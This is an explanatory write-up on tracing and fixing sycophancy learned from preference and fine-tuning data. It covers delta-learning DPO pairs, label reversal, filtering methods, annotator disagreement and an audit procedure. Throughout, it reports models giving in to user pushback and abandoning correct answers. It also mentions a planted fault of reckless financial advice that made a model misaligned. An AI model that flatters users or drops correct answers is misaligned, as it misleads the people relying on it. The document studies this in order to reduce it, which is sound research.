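Blank and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how strongly every response in the dataset endorses the user's stated or implied view. In 3,761 pairs, exactly one response endorsed a false view, and the labels favored that response only 10.6% of the time. When the view was true, the labels favored the endorsing response 87.3% of the time. Only about 400 of the 259,786 pairs therefore reward agreeing with a falsehood, and far more reward correcting one.

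By the measure in Shapira and colleagues' theory, these labels should make the model less sycophantic. But the theory treats each prompt separately and lets the reward take any value on it, so in the theory a pair about cooking can't affect a reply about chemistry. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on pairs that never mention a disagreement can still change how it responds to disagreement.

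### What the chosen and rejected models have in common with the student

Half of the Dolci pairs come from delta learning, in which a strong model writes every chosen response and a weak one writes every rejected response. The model being trained is meant to learn from the difference in quality. In Dolci, the strong model is Qwen3-32B and the weak one is Qwen3-0.6B. Most of the other half comes from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 selecting the chosen and rejected responses. When Blank and colleagues trained on each half separately, sycophantic agreement reached 38.1% with the delta-learning pairs and 21.1% with the GPT-judged pairs.

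Qwen3-32B gives in to the same pushback 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6% of the time. Blank and colleagues argue that DPO passes this difference on to the student. When one model, C, writes all the chosen responses and another, R, writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels for a reply y is

log(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that each teacher would write y. For replies that give in to a user, they approximate this by ln(s_C/s_R), the log-ratio of the teachers' rates of sycophantic agreement. For the two Qwen models it is about 3.1, so the implied reward strongly favors giving in, even though no pair shows a model doing so.

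In a test of this, nine teachers from three model families generated new responses to the delta-learning prompts, and 15 more student models were trained with DPO. The log-ratio predicted the students' sycophancy with an R² of 0.76.

The correlation may partly reflect the teachers' general ability, because bigger models in a family are often more sycophantic. Across the 16 pairings whose rates the appendix lists, the log-ratio of the teachers' sycophancy gives an R² of 0.77, and the log-ratio of their parameter counts gives 0.82. That difference is too small to be meaningful with so few runs.

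Two sets of teachers help separate the effect of a teacher's size from that of its sycophancy. Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B (5.3% against 6.7%), yet students gave in 24.5% of the time when the larger model's responses were the chosen ones and 6.6% when the smaller model's were. This fits size better than sycophancy. In the OLMo 2 family, the smaller model is more sycophantic, and choosing its responses produced the more sycophantic student (17.9% against 11.9%), which fits sycophancy better. DPO may be passing on a mixture of habits that separate strong models from weak ones, such as readiness to do as the user asks, since several of the pushback messages are instructions to correct the answer.

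Other experiments show more clearly that the contrast between the two responses matters. Fine-tuning the SFT checkpoint on the chosen responses alone raised sycophantic agreement only to 21.3%, while six other training objectives that use both good and bad examples raised it to between 32% and 45%. The result also holds for Tülu 3, an earlier model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Its original DPO stage lowered sycophantic agreement from 11.4% to 7.0%, but when Blank and colleagues kept Tülu's prompts and had the two Qwen models write new responses, DPO raised it to 27.0%.

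### Removing the pairs that look responsible

Blank and colleagues next applied Xiao and Aranguri's activation method, which had reduced a harmful behavior in OLMo 2 by 63%. They built a probe from replies to pushback, then retrained without the Dolci preference pairs it ranked highest. Even removing 60,000 pairs had little effect on sycophantic agreement.

The probe may have been weaker than the original because each checkpoint read its own replies, a setup that had steered OLMo 2 less effectively. The replies in this test were also only a few tokens long, which left little text to average over. But the smaller test by Fel and colleagues, which removed 30,000 pairs, also reduced the trait only slightly.

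A second method, logit-linear selection, needs no probe. Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) designed it to find ordinary-looking pairs that teach a model to act as if it had received a particular instruction. It works in three steps:

1. Write an instruction s that produces the behavior. Blank and colleagues used one telling the model to change its answers when someone disputes them, which raised the rate of changed answers from 22.6% to 38.6%.
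2. For each response, calculate how much the instruction raises its log-probability, Δ = log π(y | x, s) − log π(y | x), where x is the prompt.
3. Score the pair as Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected), divided by the combined length of the responses.

The choice of instruction mattered here too. An instruction to be extremely sycophantic and always agree raised the rate by only 0.8 points, which suggests that naming a trait works less well than giving examples of the behavior.

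Blank and colleagues trained students on the 25,000 highest-scoring delta-learning pairs and compared them with students trained on 25,000 random ones. Under the settings of Aden-Ali and colleagues, the selected pairs produced at most three points more sycophantic agreement. Under the original OLMo 3 settings there was no difference, and removing the selected pairs from the data didn't reduce sycophancy. The same method did find pairs that made the student more sycophantic in Tulu 2.5, a preference collection that doesn't use delta learning, so it evidently works when a dataset has such pairs.

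### How many random pairs does it take?

Random subsets of the delta-learning data gave the following rates of sycophantic agreement.

| Delta-learning pairs used | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| All, about 125,000 | 38.1% |

About 75,000 random pairs are enough to match the official DPO checkpoint, so it is unsurprising that removing 60,000 pairs failed. Even if every removed pair had come from the delta-learning half, about 65,000 would have remained in that half, and according to the table, that many pairs can raise the rate to nearly 30% on their own.

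Part of the rise may come from longer training. Each run made a single pass through its data, so a run on 10,000 pairs took about a twelfth as many steps as one on the full dataset. Training on the small subsets for as many steps as the full run would show whether the model needs more pairs or only more steps.

### Why reversing every label works when removal fails

Blank and colleagues then reversed every label in the delta-learning data, so that Qwen3-0.6B's responses were chosen and Qwen3-32B's were rejected. Sycophantic agreement fell to 0.6%, compared with 12.5% for the SFT checkpoint. With the original labels, it was 38.1% in the detailed results, although the main text gives 35%.

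Suppose each of the 125,000 pairs pushes the model toward giving in by one unit. Removing 60,000 of them leaves a push of 65,000 units. Reversing all the labels changes the push from +125,000 to −125,000, and the teachers' log-ratio from about +3.1 to −3.1. Removal can only bring a uniform push closer to zero, whereas reversal changes its sign. Reversal also needs no ranking because it treats every pair alike.

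If some pairs pushed much harder than others, a good ranking could put them first, and removing a quarter of the data might eliminate most of the effect. That didn't happen, so either the pushes are nearly equal or the scores measured something else. Nearly equal pushes seem likelier, because two quite different methods failed on the delta-learning pairs and one of them succeeded on other data.

Reversal identifies the cause but doesn't fix the problem. The student also learned other habits from the weaker model, and its accuracy on the full set of multiple-choice questions fell from 57.7% to 39.3%. Some of that loss is an artifact, since 21% of its answers contained no recognizable letter, mostly because a 16-token limit cut off wordy replies. But even when an answer contained a recognizable letter, accuracy was only about 50%. The reversed model also didn't resist users' wrong suggestions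 in general, giving in 81.7% of the time when the user named a specific wrong option.

Blank and colleagues recommend drawing the chosen and rejected responses from similarly sycophantic models, which developers can approximate by having a judge pick from a large pool. Training on the GPT-judged half of Dolci still raised the sycophancy rate from 12.5% to 21.1%, so using a pool reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

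### How much of the trait comes before preference training?

Yang and colleagues reach a conclusion that seems to contradict this. They tested OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 (a three-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face) at each stage of training. Their three benchmarks measure whether a model abandons a correct answer after a rebuttal, agrees with opinions in a user's self-description, or is too protective of the user's self-image when giving advice.

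The SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. Three of those increases were in OLMo 3, the model in which Blank and colleagues found the large effect, and the fourth was in Tülu 3's agreement with opinions.

Both groups tested the same OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints, so we can compare their results on abandoning correct answers directly.

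| Test | OLMo 3 after SFT | OLMo 3 after DPO | Tülu 3 after SFT | Tülu 3 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues, no alternative named | 12.5% | 31.6% | 11.4% | 7.0% |
| Blank and colleagues, wrong option named | 97.5% | 96.7% | 71.4% | 61.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, math questions | 46.9% | 53.5% | 27.6% | 23.0% |
| Yang and colleagues, medical questions | 86.7% | 82.2% | 79.6% | 69.9% |
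| Yang and colleagues, both sets | 60.5% | 63.8% | 50.9% | 45.1% |

The two studies differ more in the pressure they apply than in the models they test. In Yang and colleagues' test, a language model invents a plausible wrong answer, and the rebuttal insists on it, sometimes with a made-up justification or citation. Half of the rebuttals come before the tested model has answered. When Blank and colleagues named a wrong option, OLMo 3 gave in almost every time at both checkpoints, which left little room for DPO to raise the rate. DPO did make the model more likely to give in to vague pressure. When a user merely called its answer wrong, the SFT model usually kept it, but the DPO model often didn't.

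The studies use different metrics, which widens the gap. Yang and colleagues express the SFT score as a share of the later score, which is 95% for OLMo 3 on their rebuttal test. The same calculation gives 40% for Blank and colleagues' main test. The questions also differ in difficulty. Blank and colleagues kept only questions that even a 0.6-billion-parameter model gets right, and required single-letter answers. Yang and colleagues used free-form answers to math and medical questions, and calculated each checkpoint's rate only on the questions it first answered correctly.

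In both studies, DPO reduced sycophantic agreement in Tülu 3, so preference training doesn't always affect the trait in the same way. Much of the trait is in place by the end of SFT, as Yang and colleagues found, and one way of making preference pairs adds a good deal more, as Blank and colleagues found. An auditor who wants to know why a model backs down when asked "Are you sure?" should therefore build the target set from messages like that one.

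Yang and colleagues also extracted a sycophancy direction from each final model's activations and measured how strongly samples from each stage's training data aligned with it. SFT and preference data scored about the same per example, but OLMo 3 trained on roughly 17 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. In all three families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from SFT.

This is weaker evidence than the benchmark results. In OLMo 3, adding the direction at the chosen layer raised judged sycophancy only from 27.2 to 28.0 out of 100, so the direction may not capture the trait well. The highest-scoring OLMo 3 dataset consists of math word problems about invented characters, such as a skeptical farmer weighing his cattle. Yang and colleagues describe the high scorers as subjective texts with warm words and named people, which isn't the same as sycophancy. Averaging the scores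 also ignores the labels, and reversing the labels in the Dolci data, with the text unchanged, turned a large increase in sycophancy into a large decrease.

OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 2.2 points during DPO and by 11.7 points during the reinforcement learning that followed. The public data for the reinforcement learning stage contains prompts and rewards but no responses, so there are no pairs to trace.

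### Filtering the SFT data instead

If much of the trait is present by the end of SFT, the SFT examples are the next place to look. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee tested whether removing flagged SFT examples changes what OLMo 3 7B learns. They studied seven behaviors, none of them sycophancy. The closest was telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and the others included bold formatting, giving both sides of an argument, a liberal lean and refusing harmful requests.

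To limit compute, they fine-tuned an adapter on the pre-SFT checkpoint using about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data for the reasoning version of OLMo 3. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC influence scores, activation comparisons, a trained probe and a language-model judge, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again.

For most behaviors, no method worked better than removing the same number of examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples pair the word "valid" with words like "feelings," yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model less likely to tell users their feelings were valid. Deleting every bold marker from the training text didn't make the model use bold less often.

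Refusal was the exception, and the probe and the judge were best at reducing it. Rosser and Lee also tested the reverse. A model trained only on coding problems didn't refuse more than the starting checkpoint, but adding the examples flagged for refusal to its training data made it refuse more.

Researchers tested the methods on a fault they had planted in the training data. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and training on this mixture made the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Each method then removed 6,000 examples from the mixture.

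| Method | Harmful examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation comparison | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The methods can therefore find a concentrated cause, and the judge, which reads each example, did best. EK-FAC found more of the harmful examples than the activation comparison, but correcting the examples it flagged reduced the behavior much less. The number of bad examples a method catches therefore does not reliably predict the effect of retraining.

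Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failures. SFT may teach the behaviors through small contributions from nearly all the examples, as Blank and colleagues suggest for sycophantic agreement in preference pairs. Or the model may have learned them earlier, as part of several assistant personas, and SFT may only bring them out. Before SFT, OLMo 3 goes through a mid-training stage that includes instruction-following and reasoning data.

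The researchers lean toward the second explanation for most of the behaviors. Training only on coding problems, or only on reasoning problems, brought out nearly all of them to some degree. Making the starting checkpoint begin its reply with "Okay" also moved it toward the fine-tuned model's behavior, without any training. Validating feelings seems to be an exception. The starting checkpoint didn't readily do it even when the researchers wrote the start of a response that led up to it, so SFT probably taught it, yet filtering couldn't remove it. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for this behavior, when they started from an earlier checkpoint that had skipped mid-training.

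The reduced training run limits how far these results extend. Of the small model's answers, 49% passed the researchers' test of whether an answer was usable and in character for an assistant, compared with 98% for the published SFT model. Some apparent behavior changes may only reflect how well a run turned the starting checkpoint into an assistant. In one case, the probe seemed to remove references to ethical frameworks, but the retrained model had also stayed close to the starting checkpoint on every other behavior.

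The experiment also used single SFT responses, which have no rejected counterpart and so no labels to reverse. In a preference dataset, reversing all the labels can reveal a cause that deletion misses because it is spread across many comparisons. If SFT only brings out a trait, finding its cause would require a test at an earlier stage, such as comparing models trained with and without mid-training.

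## Should a flagged comparison be removed, relabeled or kept?

Even when a cause is concentrated enough for a ranking to find it, an auditor still has to decide whether to remove, relabel or keep the flagged pairs. These options can be compared using numbers from the survey by Min and colleagues, in which people rejudged 100 pairs flagged for length and 100 random ones. The table leaves out the pairs the raters called ties.

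| Action | 100 flagged pairs | 100 random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 38 right, 47 wrong | 69 right, 13 wrong |
| Remove all | None left | None left |
| Relabel all | 47 right, 38 wrong | 13 right, 69 wrong |
| Read each pair and relabel the wrong ones | 85 right | 82 right |

Relabeling every flagged pair fixes 47 labels and breaks 38, a net gain of only nine. Removing them all discards 38 good labels to get rid of 47 bad ones. Reading all 100 and relabeling only the wrong ones fixes all 47 and breaks none, at about 2.1 readings per corrected label. Reading random pairs takes 7.7, so even a mediocre ranking saves a lot of work for people who plan to read the pairs anyway.

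### When blind relabeling pays

Blind relabeling increases the number of correct labels only when more than half of the decided labels are wrong. Among the pairs flagged for length, 55% of the decided labels are wrong, so relabeling them would help slightly. Among the random pairs, only 16% are wrong, and relabeling them would cut the number of correct labels from 69 to 13. For sycophancy, relabeling the flagged pairs would gain 19 correct labels, and relabeling the random ones would lose 26.

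Comparing relabeling with removal also requires knowing how much harm a wrong label does relative to the good that a right one does. Call this ratio k, and suppose that w of the flagged labels are wrong and c are right. The net value of each option is then

keep = c − k × w, remove = 0, relabel = w − k × c

If k is 1, the better of keeping and relabeling always does at least as well as removal. But k is probably above 1 for obvious pairs, because a correct label mostly repeats what the model has learned from other pairs, while a wrong one contradicts them and produces a large gradient. With k at 2, keeping the 100 flagged length pairs is worth −56, relabeling them −29 and removing them 0. Relabeling beats removal only when w is more than k times c, and for these pairs w is 1.24 times c. For the random pairs, keeping is best unless k is above 5.3.

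The rule applies to each part of a ranking separately. Suppose the next 100 pairs on the length list contain 30 wrong labels and 55 right ones. Relabeling only the first hundred would increase the number of correct labels, but relabeling both hundreds would leave 16 fewer than relabeling neither. An auditor should read samples from several depths in the ranking and stop relabeling where the wrong labels no longer outnumber the right ones.

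If half of the labels at some depth are wrong, a sample of 85 decided pairs will contain 42 or 43 wrong ones on average, give or take about five. Finding 47 is therefore weak evidence that most of the labels at that depth are wrong. It would take about 52 wrong labels to be reasonably sure.

Counting labels also isn't enough to predict how much a trait will change. In the OLMo 2 experiments by Xiao and Aranguri, removing 3,000 pairs worked better than relabeling them under all three informed rankings, although relabeling should have had the larger effect. With 30,000 pairs, relabeling worked better under two of the rankings, but it had side effects on math and on refusals of harmless requests. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that relabeling needs a minimum number of corrected pairs to overcome the noise. That doesn't explain why removing so few pairs works, since removal adds no corrected pairs.

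### Mistakes and differences in taste

All of these counts treat a label as wrong if a later reader disagreed with it, and some of those labels are mistakes. In one pair flagged for length, a user asks how scientists know what dinosaurs looked like. The chosen response contradicts itself by saying that small dinosaurs such as velociraptors "were also very large", which is a flaw whatever a reader thinks about length. The shorter rejected response mentions fossil bones and computer modeling.

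Other labels are harder to call wrong. In a pair flagged for sycophancy, a user remarks that "God bless" is still a good sentiment. Both responses agree, but the chosen one is warm and wishes the user continued blessings, while the rejected one is more detached. Someone who prefers the chosen response for its warmth hasn't made an error.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied such differences in *Diverging Preferences*, using two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response. The researchers called a pair divisive if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless everyone had at most a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divisive. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, allowing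 more than one per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

More than 75% of the disagreements involved style or an underspecified prompt. Multiplying the share of pairs with a disagreement by the share of disagreements with each cause gives a rough estimate of how common each cause is. Annotators disagreed about the amount of detail in about 15% of all MultiPref pairs and 11% of HelpSteer2 pairs, and about errors in about 5% to 6% of the pairs in each dataset.

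Nobody seems to have sorted flagged pairs into mistakes and differences in taste. If the 47 disputed length labels had the same mix of causes as these divisive pairs, about 18 to 21 would involve a dispute over detail and 7 to 11 would involve an error. The real number of errors could be much higher, because influence scores may pick out worse pairs than a random draw. Min and colleagues acknowledge that annotators interpret "helpful" differently, but report that the chosen responses in the pairs flagged for length often contained false information. There is no similar estimate for warmth because Zhang and colleagues had no category for it.

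A reward model's margin can't separate divisive pairs from pairs where annotators agreed. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favored one response about as strongly on both, even after training on every annotator's label. A reward model that predicts a range of rewards for each response was better at telling the two apart, raising the area under the ROC curve by 0.16. Training such a model requires several labels per pair, which many public datasets lack.

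### Whose preferences should the labels record?

A developer can treat a label as a report of what an annotator liked or as an instruction to the model. If it is an instruction, a label that contradicts the developer's written standard needs correcting, even if the annotator was sincere, because the developer is responsible for how the model behaves with the many people who never labeled anything. For example, an annotator who enjoys flattery shouldn't be able to teach a medical assistant to confirm a mistaken diagnosis.

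Other researchers want to preserve what annotators preferred. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and as signal when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. It argues that researchers should capture and analyze the second kind. On this view, relabeling every pair flagged for length replaces the annotators' preference for detail with a preference for brevity, which doesn't make the data cleaner.

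The two kinds of disagreement can occur together. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of the sources of disagreement, points out that ambiguous language can lead different groups of annotators to read the same text in systematically different ways. Clarifying a guideline might then remove a real difference between groups along with the confusion.

Keeping a divisive label isn't neutral either, because an ordinary reward model trained on one label per pair learns a single answer for everybody and so turns one annotator's taste into a general rule. Preserving preferences is therefore easiest to justify when developers collect several labels per pair and use a method that can represent the split. Correction has the strongest justification when a pair clearly violates a standard that existed before the audit, as the dinosaur pair violates a requirement to be accurate. Without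 such a standard, an auditor has little basis for relabeling pairs like the "God bless" one.

### Acting on groups that a person can describe

An influence score doesn't show why a pair was flagged, so it's hard to tell whether a standard covers the pair. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) instead sorts pairs by readable descriptions of how the two responses differ.

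The method converts each response to a vector with a text-embedding model and subtracts one vector from the other. A sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. The sign of a feature's value shows which response has more of the property. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the responses differ. A second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't match the feature's values. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant.

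Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The results were clearest for LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors compare answers from two models. Refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points, and avoiding sexual descriptions or roleplay lowered it by 14. The researchers considered three of the five features with the largest effects potentially unsafe. In the pairs they read with high values of the refusal feature, one response correctly refused a toxic request, the other often produced unsafe content, and visitors overwhelmingly chose the less safe one.

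They then swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of the pairs with the strongest refusal feature and trained a three-billion-parameter reward model. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Scores for other abilities, including math and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error.

This effect per relabeled pair is much larger than in the length and sycophancy experiments, and the break-even rule helps explain why. Most labels in this group are wrong by the safety standard, so relabeling makes few correct labels wrong. A person can also approve or reject the relabeling rule after reading a few dozen pairs, instead of judging 1,000 pairs separately.

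However, the study reports no control with 1,000 randomly relabeled pairs and doesn't compare relabeling with removal. It tested only a reward model, so the effect on a chatbot is unknown. At 46.2% accuracy, the reward model still fails more than half of the safety questions. The features describe what annotators' choices correlate with, not how training on a pair changes a model.

The description of a flagged group of comparisons can also be misleading. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that mentioned environmental sustainability did 34 points worse. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. Hostility to the subject was a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as center or left-leaning. Relabeling those comparisons would have trained a reward model to favor responses that stray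 from the prompt.

The method also works much better on some datasets than others. The features captured 93% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance in predicting labels on LMArena, but only 30% on Anthropic's data, which Min and colleagues audited. They probably also miss factual errors, because text embeddings are unlikely to reflect whether an answer is correct. To detect length bias, an auditor would have to drop the control for word count, because that control hides the bias.

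Movva and colleagues suggest learning each person's preference on divisive features instead of correcting labels. They estimated how much each feature's effect varied between people in Community Alignment, a dataset that records who labeled each pair. The most divisive feature was whether a response used paragraphs or lists. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each person's weight on this one feature from 16 conversations raised the area under the curve for predicting their other choices by 1.1 points. The gain is small, but the developer decides which tastes the model may adapt to and can exclude political ones.

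### An order of work

These results suggest the following sequence for an audit.

1. Define the trait and the target set. Write down the standard before looking at any ranking, so that the flagged pairs don't shape it. Hold back part of the target set for testing.

2. Rank the pairs by an attribution method and by at least one simple rule, such as the difference in length or a language model's judgment. If the attribution method flags mostly the same pairs as the simple rule, use the simple rule.

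3. Read a sample. Mix flagged pairs from several depths with random ones, hide the labels, and have at least two people judge each pair as wrong, right, tied or a matter of taste. Record separately the pairs in which both responses are bad. Reading won't expose a diffuse signal like the one Blank and colleagues found in the OLMo 3 preference data, where 5.93% of chosen responses and 6.41% of rejected ones agreed with the user.

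4. Choose an action for each group. Relabel when wrong labels clearly outnumber right ones and the rejected responses deserve to win. Remove when the counts are close or both responses are bad. For example, Min and colleagues show a flagged pair about Myanmar in which the chosen response calls itself a human rights organization and the rejected one claims to have already updated its databases. Swapping them would reward a different false claim. Keep the pairs that differ only in taste. If deletion would cost too many good labels, add counterexamples, such as pairs with the same content at two lengths. If the signal is diffuse, change which models write the responses.

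5. Retrain with controls, including the same number of random pairs treated the same way and several runs of each condition. Test one action at a time, since a combined change won't show which part worked.

6. Check for new traits in the language model itself, using prompts outside the target set. Measure confidence, formatting, accuracy and refusals of harmless requests along with the original trait. Don't rely on test data that shares the faulty labels. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's ratings with the 1,000 labels swapped, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points.
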